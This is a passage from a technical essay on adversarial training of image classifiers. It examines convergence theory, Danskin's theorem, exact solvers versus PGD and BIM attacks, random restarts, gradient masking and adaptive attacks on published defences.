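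FOSC does detect the loop in the two-pixel example, where c is 0.9 at one of BIM's two points and 4.2 at the other. But at the true peak, which lies on the kink, c is 0.28 with the gradient from one side and 3.08 with the gradient from the other. Only a suitable average of the two gradients gives zero. On a ReLU network, a FOSC value above zero therefore doesn't prove that the attack could have done better.

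Some papers prove that adversarial training as a whole converges. In *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022) show that their method, which spreads training over many machines, approaches a stationary point of the worst-case loss at a rate of 1/√T after T iterations, the standard rate for ordinary training. But they assume that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning it curves downward in every direction by at least a fixed amount. Such a loss has exactly one maximum in the box, and careful gradient ascent will find it.

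Cross-entropy on a ReLU network can't satisfy this assumption. Within each linear region, the class scores are linear in the pixels, and the cross-entropy of linear scores is convex, so the loss curves upward or not at all. Consistent with this, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dipped between pairs of local maxima. Zhang and colleagues say that they need the assumption to make the analysis tractable, and that subtracting a penalty for large perturbations can justify it. This works if the network is smooth and the penalty is heavy enough, but the attack then solves a different problem, in which the objective favors images close to the original.

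Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*, drop the concavity assumption. They study groups of learners that share weights with their neighbours and prove convergence to the vicinity of an approximate stationary point. The remaining error has one part proportional to the learning rate and another proportional to ε², which comes from solving the inner search only approximately. The second part is small because the box is small. It doesn't shrink with more attack steps, and their algorithms allow a one-step attack as well as PGD, so the theorem is no reason to prefer BIM to FGSM.

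### Danskin's theorem and tied perturbations

Suppose now that the inner search were exact. Adversarial training would still need Danskin's theorem to turn the worst perturbation into a useful change of weights. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in the box around one image, and Δ*(θ) for the set of perturbations that attain it. If the loss has a continuous gradient in the weights, the theorem gives the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction h:

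$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

When only one perturbation attains the maximum, φ is differentiable and its gradient equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. A small step against that gradient lowers φ. Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger corollary that the loss gradient at any exact maximiser gives a descent direction for φ if it isn't zero.

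Their proof shows only that moving along the gradient raises φ, and from this they conclude that moving against the gradient lowers it. That inference is sound for a differentiable function. But φ has a kink wherever several perturbations tie for the highest loss, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions, as |t| does at t = 0.

Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to the corollary, in which a step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. A case with one pixel and two weights is enough to see how this can happen. Let ε = 1 and

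$$L(\theta,\delta)=\theta_1\delta^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_2\,(1+3\delta)$$

At θ = (1, 0) the loss is δ², so δ = 1 and δ = −1 tie for the maximum of 1. The gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 2) at δ = 1 and (1, −1) at δ = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the possible updates are as follows.

| Vector subtracted | New weights | Loss at δ = 1 | Loss at δ = −1 | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
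| 0.1 × (1, 2), from δ = 1 | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 × (1, −1), from δ = −1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 × (1, 0), a mixture | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training on either adversarial example lowers its loss but raises the other's, and because the two losses were tied, the worst-case loss goes up. A perfect inner search wouldn't help, since both perturbations are already optimal. A step using the mixture in the last row, one third of the gradient at δ = 1 plus two thirds of the gradient at δ = −1, lowers both losses.

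As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which looks for such mixtures. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the full set of tied perturbations may be infinite, so DDi uses a finite collection of adversarial examples and finds the best weighted average of their gradients.

The result for a unique worst perturbation still holds, and exact ties are presumably rare in a real network, but near-ties can cause the same problem when the learning rate is large enough to overshoot. In the example, starting from θ = (1, 0.01) makes δ = 1 the only maximiser, with a loss of 1.02, but an update of the same size still raises the highest loss to 1.09. Near-ties may be common, because Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times and found widely separated maxima with very similar losses.

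However, one bad update need not ruin a training run. After the update in the first row of the table, δ = −1 is the only worst perturbation. Two more ordinary updates, both using its gradient, lower the highest loss to 0.9 and then 0.7. Over the three updates, training has used the two gradients in the same proportions as the mixture. This works because the example's loss is linear in the weights. For any loss that is convex in the weights, as Cao and colleagues note, the gradient at a maximiser is still a subgradient, a substitute for the gradient at a kink, and methods that follow subgradients can make progress over many steps even when single steps raise the loss. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so this reasoning applies there only by analogy.

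Latorre and colleagues' experiments suggest that the flaw matters in some networks but not in the usual ones. On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales the signals inside a network). PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and the researchers say current theory can't explain why.

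An attack may also stop at a lower peak. For this case, Mądry and colleagues propose applying Danskin's theorem to a smaller part of the box, where the local maximum that PGD found is also the highest point. The update then lowers the worst-case loss over that part. This reasonably explains why training on imperfect attacks does some good, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the rest of the box, where the loss may already be higher. Liang and colleagues state a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses, which also requires at least one true maximiser. They warn that a wrong point can give a gradient of zero, in which case training stops although the worst-case loss is still high.

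Even exact search and exact gradients would not ensure that training converges. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns, each giving the best response to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium, which is robust. FGSM already finds the worst perturbation for a linear classifier, so a better attack would not fix this. According to *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, two basic questions remain unresolved for deep networks: which notion of a solution can be computed efficiently, and whether any algorithm can avoid cycling or diverging.

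### When the highest loss is at a correctly classified point

A network can correctly classify the point of highest cross-entropy in the box and still misclassify another point there, as in the earlier example with three classes. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this mismatch is a basic flaw in the standard method.

The argument starts from ordinary training, where cross-entropy works well as a surrogate because it is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the classification error. Lowering the bound therefore pushes the error down. An attacker wants to increase the error, however, and raising an upper bound doesn't force the error up.

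Their example allows any number of classes, K. With ten classes, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classifies the input correctly, with a loss of −ln 0.11 = 2.21. A network that gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51 misclassifies the input, but its loss is only 0.71.

The number of classes, K, determines the range of losses at which an image could be either correctly classified or misclassified. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the correct class has at most half the probability. A correctly classified image has a loss of at most ln K, which is 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. With two classes the range is empty. Cross-entropy then depends only on the gap between the two scores, and its maximiser is misclassified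 whenever any point in the box is.

Robey and colleagues also claim that the surrogate removes all guarantees for training, which seems too strong for the exact min-max objective. Any misclassified point in the box has a loss of at least 0.69, so training that pushed the true maximum below this level would rule out adversarial examples for that image, wherever the maximiser lay. The mismatch does make attacks less reliable as tests of robustness, and it may waste training effort on points that are already classified correctly.

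Their alternative gives the two sides different objectives, which is why they call the game non-zero-sum. The attacker maximises the margin loss, with a separate score gap for each wrong class j:

$$M_j(x+\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)$$

The attack maximises the value for each wrong class separately and keeps the highest result. If that result is positive, the perturbed image is an adversarial example. If the true maximum over all wrong classes is zero or less, none exists. The defender then minimises the ordinary cross-entropy at the perturbation the attacker found. Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA, for best targeted attack, and the training method BETA-AT.

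The equivalence is exact only if the attacker finds the global maximum for every wrong class. Each of those searches is as hard in the worst case as the original one. BETA runs an off-the-shelf gradient optimiser on them, so it removes the mismatch between the objectives but doesn't guarantee that the search finds the maximum. With ten classes, it also needs nine searches per image, while PGD needs one.

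As an attack, BETA nearly matched AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks that uses far more computation. On nine of the strongest published CIFAR-10 defences, at ε = 8/255, accuracies under 30 steps of BETA differed from those under AutoAttack by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets wrong classes one at a time, was equal or very slightly stronger on all nine. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the margin objective and the separate targets, which later attacks share, than from anything particular to BETA.

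The training results are more mixed. Each figure in the table below is the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks that Robey and colleagues ran. Both methods trained the same type of network with ten attack steps. The best checkpoint is the one selected on held-out data, and the last is the network at the end of training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest attacked accuracy, best | Lowest attacked accuracy, last |
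|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA-AT | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

PGD training lost about four points of attacked accuracy between its best checkpoint and its last. This is robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. BETA-AT nearly eliminated it, which Robey and colleagues take as evidence that the wrong surrogate causes it. But PGD training's best checkpoint is less than a point behind BETA-AT in attacked accuracy. If maximising cross-entropy had badly misdirected the inner search, correcting it should have raised the peak by more than that.

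There is at least one proof that the inner search succeeds with a change of this kind. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks for binary classification. Their attacker maximises a "reflected" loss, which replaces ln(1 + e^(−z)) with −ln(1 + e^z), where z is the margin in favour of the correct class. They prove that PGD on this loss converges, and they also bound the number of training iterations needed when the data are linearly separable. Robey and colleagues describe the approach as equivalent to a two-objective problem like their own.

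The reflection helps because it keeps the attacker's gradient large on images that the network classifies confidently. At z = 10, the slope of the ordinary loss is about 0.00005 and the slope of the reflected loss is almost 1. In this setting, both losses fall as z rises, so their gradients with respect to the image have the same signs. BIM and PGD with sign steps therefore take the same path with either loss, unless the ordinary gradient is too small for the computer to represent.

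Two-layer networks trained on separable data with two classes are much simpler than an ImageNet classifier, and BETA has no comparable proof for deeper networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the non-zero-sum method again but still leaves its convergence analysis to future work.

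## Multi-step attacks compared with exact solvers

On a small enough network, an exact solver tests an attack more directly than theory does. It either finds a misclassified point in the box or proves that none exists, so its results show which adversarial examples the attack missed.

### Encoding the network and the box

Most exact solvers for this problem are slow because of the ReLU units. Everything else is linear: the box amounts to the inequalities −ε ≤ x′_i − x_i ≤ ε for each pixel, and each layer computes weighted sums. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) give each ReLU a switch a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's input z always lies between l and u for images in the box, with l negative and u positive, these constraints force its output y to equal max(0, z):

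$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

If l = −2, u = 3 and z = 1, turning the switch off would require y to be at least 1 and at most 0, which is impossible. The solver must therefore turn the switch on, and the constraints then require y to equal 1.

A final constraint requires some wrong class to score higher than the correct one. Together, the constraints form a mixed-integer linear program in which only the switches must be whole numbers. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the program has no solution, the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

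The solver searches by branch and bound. It first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier linear program with some extra, impossible solutions. If this looser program has no solution, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for each case.

With n switches there could be 2^n cases, but many units don't need a switch because they stay on or off throughout the box. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that an average of only 121 per image might change state. For most images, the solver never had to branch.

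This program tests for misclassification rather than maximizing cross-entropy, because cross-entropy isn't linear. The comparisons below therefore measure how often an attack finds an adversarial example when one exists, not how close it comes to the highest loss in the box.

### PGD against the exact answer

Tjeng and colleagues ran their solver on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. It resolved every image on five MNIST networks, which gives their exact adversarial error (100% minus the robust accuracy). One of these networks was trained with PGD. The other four share an architecture and were trained at four values of ε with certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

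| Training | ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact adversarial error | Share of attackable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

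(The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out images that the network misclassifies without an attack.)

At ε = 0.1, PGD was a good measure of robust accuracy, overstating it by less than one percentage point. However, among images that had adversarial examples, it failed to find one for about one in nine on one network and one in eight on the other. At ε = 0.4, it overstated robust accuracy by nearly ten points.

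PGD mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the starting point, which determines whether PGD's path leads to an adversarial example. If the nearest one is far from the original image, adversarial examples probably fill less of the box, and fewer starting points lead to them. They tested this on the four certified networks with a single random start per image, and PGD's success rate fell sharply as the distance to the nearest adversarial example approached ε. At equal distances, the rate was also lower on the networks trained for a larger ε.

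This explanation matters for BIM because it starts from a single point and so gets only one attempt per image. BIM might miss more or fewer images than PGD, but we can't tell which from these experiments because they didn't include BIM.

The exact results also come from networks that are unusually easy to verify. The PGD-trained network in the table has only 400 hidden units, and its training included a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, which tends to make verification easier. A PGD-trained convolutional network was much harder to verify. It had the same architecture as the certified ones, but an average of 546 units per image might change state. Its error was 4.10% under PGD, and the solver could only narrow the exact error to between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD may therefore have missed between 3% and 50% of the attackable images.

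These experiments also show how slow it would be to use the solver inside the training loop. The solver averaged 3.7 seconds per image on the 400-unit network, so the 600,000 solutions for ten passes over MNIST would take nearly 26 days on the same eight processors. For the PGD-trained convolutional network, the same number of solutions would take more than two and a half years, even with the solver stopped after 20 minutes on the hardest images.

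### Distance to the nearest adversarial example

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much larger an attack's perturbations are than necessary. For each of ten MNIST digits, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong labels. After each attack, they used the solver Reluplex to check whether a closer adversarial example with the same target label existed. They repeated this check in a binary search to find the smallest successful perturbation to within 0.001.

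The network had fewer than 100 hidden units, yet Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 searches in the L-infinity norm. It finished 81 of 90 on a second version of the network, trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. In the completed searches on the normally trained network, the average distance was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the solver. In those on the adversarially trained network, it was 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the solver. The solver's average improvement over the attack was about 12% on both networks.

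An error of this size would produce misses where Tjeng and colleagues found them. At ε = 0.1, an attack that overshoots by 12% succeeds if the nearest adversarial example is 0.05 away, because it finds one at 0.056, but fails if the nearest is 0.095 away, because the one it finds is at 0.106.

In many cases, the error was much larger than the average, with the solver's perturbation 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack had settled in a local minimum, often because the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. When they took a small step towards that example before running the attack, the attack converged to it. Random steps did not help much, and an attacker without a solver would not know which direction to step in.

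Carlini and colleagues conclude that these results justify gradient-based attacks as the basis of adversarial training. But they tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, not BIM or PGD. This attack uses gradients to minimise the distance plus a penalty for failing to produce the chosen wrong answer. They also write that multi-step attacks did far better than FGSM, but their results table has no figures for FGSM. Croce and Hein's search over linear regions later improved on the Carlini–Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

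Their stronger evidence for multi-step attacks comes from comparing the two networks. Reluplex finished 35 searches on both, and among these, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165. Training on an imperfect inner search therefore produced a proven fourfold gain in average distance, although in seven of the 35 cases the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training.

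### A digit that PGD could not break

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which PGD missed an adversarial example. The image is a handwritten 8 from the MNIST test set, and the network was certifiably trained with ε = 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts did not change the network's answer, but a mixed-integer solver found a point in the same L-infinity box that the network classifies as a 2.

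To see why PGD had missed the solver's point, they plotted the loss on a flat slice of the box that passes through the original image, PGD's best point and the solver's point. They identified two causes. First, the misclassified points occupy only a corner of the slice. Unless its steps become small enough, PGD keeps overshooting, and the projection back into the box makes it bounce between the edges without reaching that corner. Second, the gradient over a large part of the slice points towards PGD's solution instead of the solver's.

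The first cause can't be the only one for attacks that use sign steps, because they reach a corner easily unless the gradient's signs change along the way, as in the two-pixel example. If the signs do change, smaller steps might help. Smaller steps wouldn't fix the second cause, which requires a different starting point, and ten random ones weren't enough in this case.

One image chosen to illustrate a failure can't show how common such failures are. Gowal and colleagues also compare the same PGD attack with a solver on whole test sets. Their largest certifiably trained CIFAR-10 network had an error of 65.23% under PGD at ε = 8/255, and the solver proved that the exact error is at most 67.96%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the two figures were 6.12% and 8.05%. These differences may overstate how many attackable images PGD missed, because the upper figures include every image that the solver could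 not resolve.

### Searching activation patterns

A general-purpose solver doesn't exploit the structure of a neural network, and it can't use the images from a fast attack that almost fool the network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed BaB-Attack to use both the structure and these images, in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. It searches for the right pattern of ReLUs that are on and off, rather than moving through the box pixel by pixel. Each complete pattern corresponds to one linear region of the network, where a linear program finds the best image.

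BaB-Attack first runs a version of PGD to collect images that the network only just classifies correctly. One part of the search then works from the top down, fixing eight ReLUs at a time as on or off, which gives 256 combinations. For each combination, it computes a limit on how far the correct class's score could fall relative to a wrong one. It discards combinations that can't contain an adversarial example and continues with a random selection of the rest, favouring the most promising. Because far fewer ReLUs are left undecided, a mixed-integer solver can search the selected combinations for an adversarial example.

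The other part works from the bottom up. It takes one of the near misses and keeps most of its ReLU pattern, freeing only the units on which the near misses differ. A solver then searches for a better setting of those units.

Zhang and colleagues used this search only on images that the other methods had neither attacked successfully nor proved robust. They first ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts, and then AutoAttack. Both versions of PGD target each wrong class in turn and replace plain sign steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. They then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove the surviving images robust. The table covers six networks and excludes test images that the networks misclassified without an attack.

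| Network | ε | Broken by the first attacks | Proved robust | Unresolved | Then broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F (ordinary training) | 2/255 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 26 |

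BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 unresolved images. So half a million gradient steps per wrong class can fail to find adversarial examples that exist, but these 88 are few compared with the thousands that the first attacks found. On network A, the first attacks broke at least 97% of all attackable images, even if every image still unresolved is attackable. On network E, this lower bound is only 69%, because so many images remain unresolved.

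Most of the successes on network B depended on the bottom-up search. The top-down search broke six images by itself and 31 when combined with the bottom-up search. Running PGD again from the near misses did not help. On these images, the earlier attacks had apparently found nearly the same set of active ReLUs as an adversarial example, but could not reach one by following the gradient. A version of BIM with momentum, which also follows a running average of past gradients, broke none of the 3,200 images, though these had already survived much stronger attacks.

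Zhang and colleagues also tested two certifiably trained CIFAR-10 networks from the study by Tjeng and colleagues. On the smaller network, ordinary PGD had broken about 909 images in the earlier study. The stronger attacks broke 1,071, and α,β-CROWN proved all the others robust. On the larger network, the count rose from about 359 to 463, with one image unresolved. The stronger attacks, which search the box directly, therefore broke almost every vulnerable image that PGD had missed on these two networks.

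### Unresolved images

If no attack succeeds on an image and no solver proves it robust, its robustness is unknown. A large number of such images can easily result from the solver's limitations. Tjeng and colleagues checked one certifiably trained MNIST network with two programs that solved the same equations. The commercial program Gurobi resolved every image and gave an exact adversarial error of 4.38%. The free program GLPK could only bound the error between 3.50% and 7.30%. PGD's estimate of 4.11% was close to the exact figure, but with GLPK alone it might have looked like a serious underestimate.

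Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. On a network with one hidden layer, the solver could only bound the adversarial error between 14.36% and 30.81%. They then set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. The error without an attack barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the range narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. The sparser network computes a slightly different function, so its range does not strictly apply to the original network. Still, most of the original uncertainty probably came from the solver.

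Solvers have improved since then, and researchers compare them at a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN ranked first of seven tools in the latest edition. α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound with fast approximate bounds, and turns to mixed-integer programs for smaller networks. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still describes branch and bound as the backbone of advanced verifiers like this one.

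The competition scores don't measure the remaining gap between attack and proof. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing when it runs out of time. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, however many problems it left unresolved. Kaulen and colleagues note that the correct answers generally aren't known in advance, so the organisers don't know which unresolved problems have counterexamples.

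Some research on certified training reports accuracy under attack next to verified accuracy, and makes the attack as strong as possible. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) calls a network empirically robust only if it withstands both a 40-step PGD attack and the attacks that run during branch and bound.

For PGD-trained networks of useful size, the solver can fail to add anything to the PGD result. Gowal and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and its error at ε = 8/255 was 75.95% under PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts. Within the time limit, their solver could not improve on the trivial upper bound of 100%, so the network's robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to about 24%.

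## More steps, restarts and stronger attacks

When a network is too large for an exact solver, researchers can test a search only by trying stronger attacks. They take more steps, start from more points or switch to another attack, and check whether the loss or the error rate rises. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the original attack was near the optimum, and the evidence is stronger when the new attack differs more from the original.

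### One hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues ran the best-known experiment supporting PGD. They took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each image, and ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers.

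The runs reached different local maxima of the loss. Their end points were typically about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. The loss halfway between two end points was clearly lower than at either, but still well above the loss at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so they would have lowered the loss if the linear approximation behind FGSM had held.

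If the box contains many local maxima of the loss with nearly equal values, an attack only has to find one of them. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that other gradient attacks won't do much better than PGD. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

Their caveat about isolated higher peaks matters because random restarts can miss even wide regions of a high-dimensional box. If more than about 0.003% of starting points led to a much higher peak, 100,000 restarts would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it. But a region with less than 0.003% of the volume can still span most of the box's width in every dimension. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a smaller box with sides 98% as long as the original's has only about one eight-millionth of the volume, and 100,000 random starts would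 probably all miss it.

Ten images are also a small sample. If one image in five had such a peak, a random sample of ten would contain none of them about 11% of the time. Even a small difference in loss can change whether the network's answer is right. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, going from 40 steps of PGD to 100 steps with 20 restarts added about 390 misclassified digits.

### Why a plateau can mislead

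BIM's results also level off quickly, at about five steps in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They attribute this to the well-behaved loss surface that Mądry and colleagues had reported, and conclude that training with five steps should work about as well as training with 30.

The measure of success was the error rate at a given number of steps divided by BIM's error rate at 30 steps. A ratio of 1 means that a short run of BIM did as well as a long one, but both could have missed the same adversarial examples.

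Different BIM runs on an image are quite likely to miss the same examples, because they all start at the same point, climb the same loss and follow the same rule. In the earlier two-pixel example, BIM never leaves the diagonal, so runs with more and finer steps settle near a loss of 0.36. Someone who saw only those results might easily mistake 0.36 for the maximum, which is 0.92.

Liu and colleagues report a real case of this kind with ATDA, a defence that trains on FGSM examples and adds a loss term meant to make the network treat clean and attacked images alike. They trained ATDA networks at two learning rates and attacked them with FGSM, BIM and PGD. BIM and PGD both took 30 steps of ε/30 and differed only in the starting point.

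| Dataset | Learning rate | Accuracy under FGSM | Under BIM(30,30) | Under PGD(30,30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | higher | 96.37% | 73.97% | 54.75% |
| MNIST | lower | 98.03% | 19.91% | 1.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | higher | 83.59% | 49.41% | 32.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | lower | 84.03% | 33.82% | 11.37% |

PGD fooled the second MNIST network on at least 1,868 test digits where BIM failed. The random start helped PGD even though it moved about half of the pixels away from the limit they needed to reach. Those pixels cannot get there in 30 steps of ε/30. BIM starts from the original image, so its 30 steps are just enough to reach any corner of the box, but on this network following the gradient evidently did not take it to a good one.

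Training on one-step examples is a known cause of misleading gradients near the original image. ATDA networks are trained this way, so BIM probably does much better on most other networks. But Liu and colleagues also saw a milder version of the problem after BIM training. They added ATDA's extra loss term to BIM training, and accuracy under PGD fell noticeably once the term's weight reached 0.15. Accuracy under BIM stayed the same or fell slightly, so a test with BIM alone would have missed most of the damage.

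Restarts are worth little to BIM, since it would repeat exactly the same path. For PGD, suppose that a fraction q of random starts leads to an adversarial example for some image. The chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is then

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a single run succeeds with probability q = 5%, then 20 independent runs have a 64% chance of at least one success. If q is zero because following the gradients doesn't lead to an adversarial example from any start, extra runs don't help, and the attacker needs a different loss or method.

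### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead attacks even though adversarial examples remain. It's easy to produce by accident. For example, a network might give the correct class a score of 2 and two other classes scores of 1 and 0. Multiplying the weights of its last layer by 200 changes these scores to 400, 200 and 0. The network still predicts the same class at every point of the box, so its robust accuracy doesn't change.

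However, attacks that use cross-entropy now fail. The network's probability for the correct class differs from 1 by about e^(−200), or 10^(−87), and the gradient of the loss shrinks along with it. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10^(−45), so the computer records a gradient of zero. The sign of zero is zero, so BIM never leaves the original image. More steps don't help, and restarts help only if one lands near a point where the network changes its answer.

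Other kinds of masking come from the design of the network. For example, a first layer that rounds each pixel to one of a few levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a way around such layers that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attack uses the real layer to compute the network's output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For a layer meant to clean up the image, the approximation can often be a function that returns its input unchanged.

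Some defences make gradients unreliable on purpose. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's predictions change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points.

Researchers look for masking by checking whether attacks rank in the expected order. A typical example is *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defence called A3. The paper reports lower accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under 20 steps or FGSM, as one would expect if the gradients are useful. An attack that sees only the network's outputs also did worse than attacks that use its gradients. If it had done better, that would have suggested that the gradients were pointing the wrong way.

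Running an attack with a large ε is another way to check it. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must give all of these grey images the same answer, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, can't exceed 10%. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence whose creators reported nearly 40% at this setting. Its creators had cited the fall in accuracy as ε increased as evidence against masking, but accuracy near 40% at ε = 0.5 shows that the attack was failing.

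### Attacks adapted to the defence

The defence with 40% accuracy was one of thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined, all from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues still found stronger ones for all thirteen with existing techniques, and substantially reduced the defences' accuracy.

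Tramèr and colleagues' most instructive case for BIM and PGD is an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on the answer. Its designers trained the networks to disagree about the wrong classes, hoping that one perturbation would not fool them all. They tested the ensemble with many attacks, including BIM, PGD and MIM (BIM with momentum), and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues considered these three attacks so alike that if one failed, the others would probably fail too.

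Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that BIM did better than PGD in the original results, which seemed odd because the two attacks differ in little but their starting points. Both had used ten steps of ε/10, which may explain the result. With these settings, BIM can move a pixel from its original value to either limit, but PGD can't move a pixel that starts on one side of its original value to the limit on the other side. The researchers took the result as a hint that the attacks had not converged, and changed the settings one at a time.

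| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, ten steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| The same, followed by the Brendel–Bethge attack | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Accuracy stayed at 10% beyond 250 steps, so PGD had converged by the usual standard. Yet an adversarial example existed for every image the model still classified correctly, and three runs per image found one for less than a third of them.

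The Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded by starting at a misclassified image far outside the box and moving along the boundary between right and wrong answers until it was close enough to the original. The attack still relied on PGD, which Tramèr and colleagues ran with ε = 0.15, fifteen times the real limit, to find the starting images rather than to search the box.

Increasing the step size made more difference than any other change in the table. It cut accuracy by 22 points without extra computation, because the number of steps stayed at ten. Ten smaller steps would have weakened the attack.

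The loss was the problem in the defence that reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. This defence was also a group of networks. Each network answered a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the pattern of answers identified the class. The code squeezed each answer into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities, and took another logarithm to compute cross-entropy. These steps did not preserve very small or very large numbers.

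Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between class scores. At ε = 0.031, this reduced accuracy from a reported 57% to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately, ran each targeted attack from five random starts, and counted an attack as successful if it caused a misclassification at any step.

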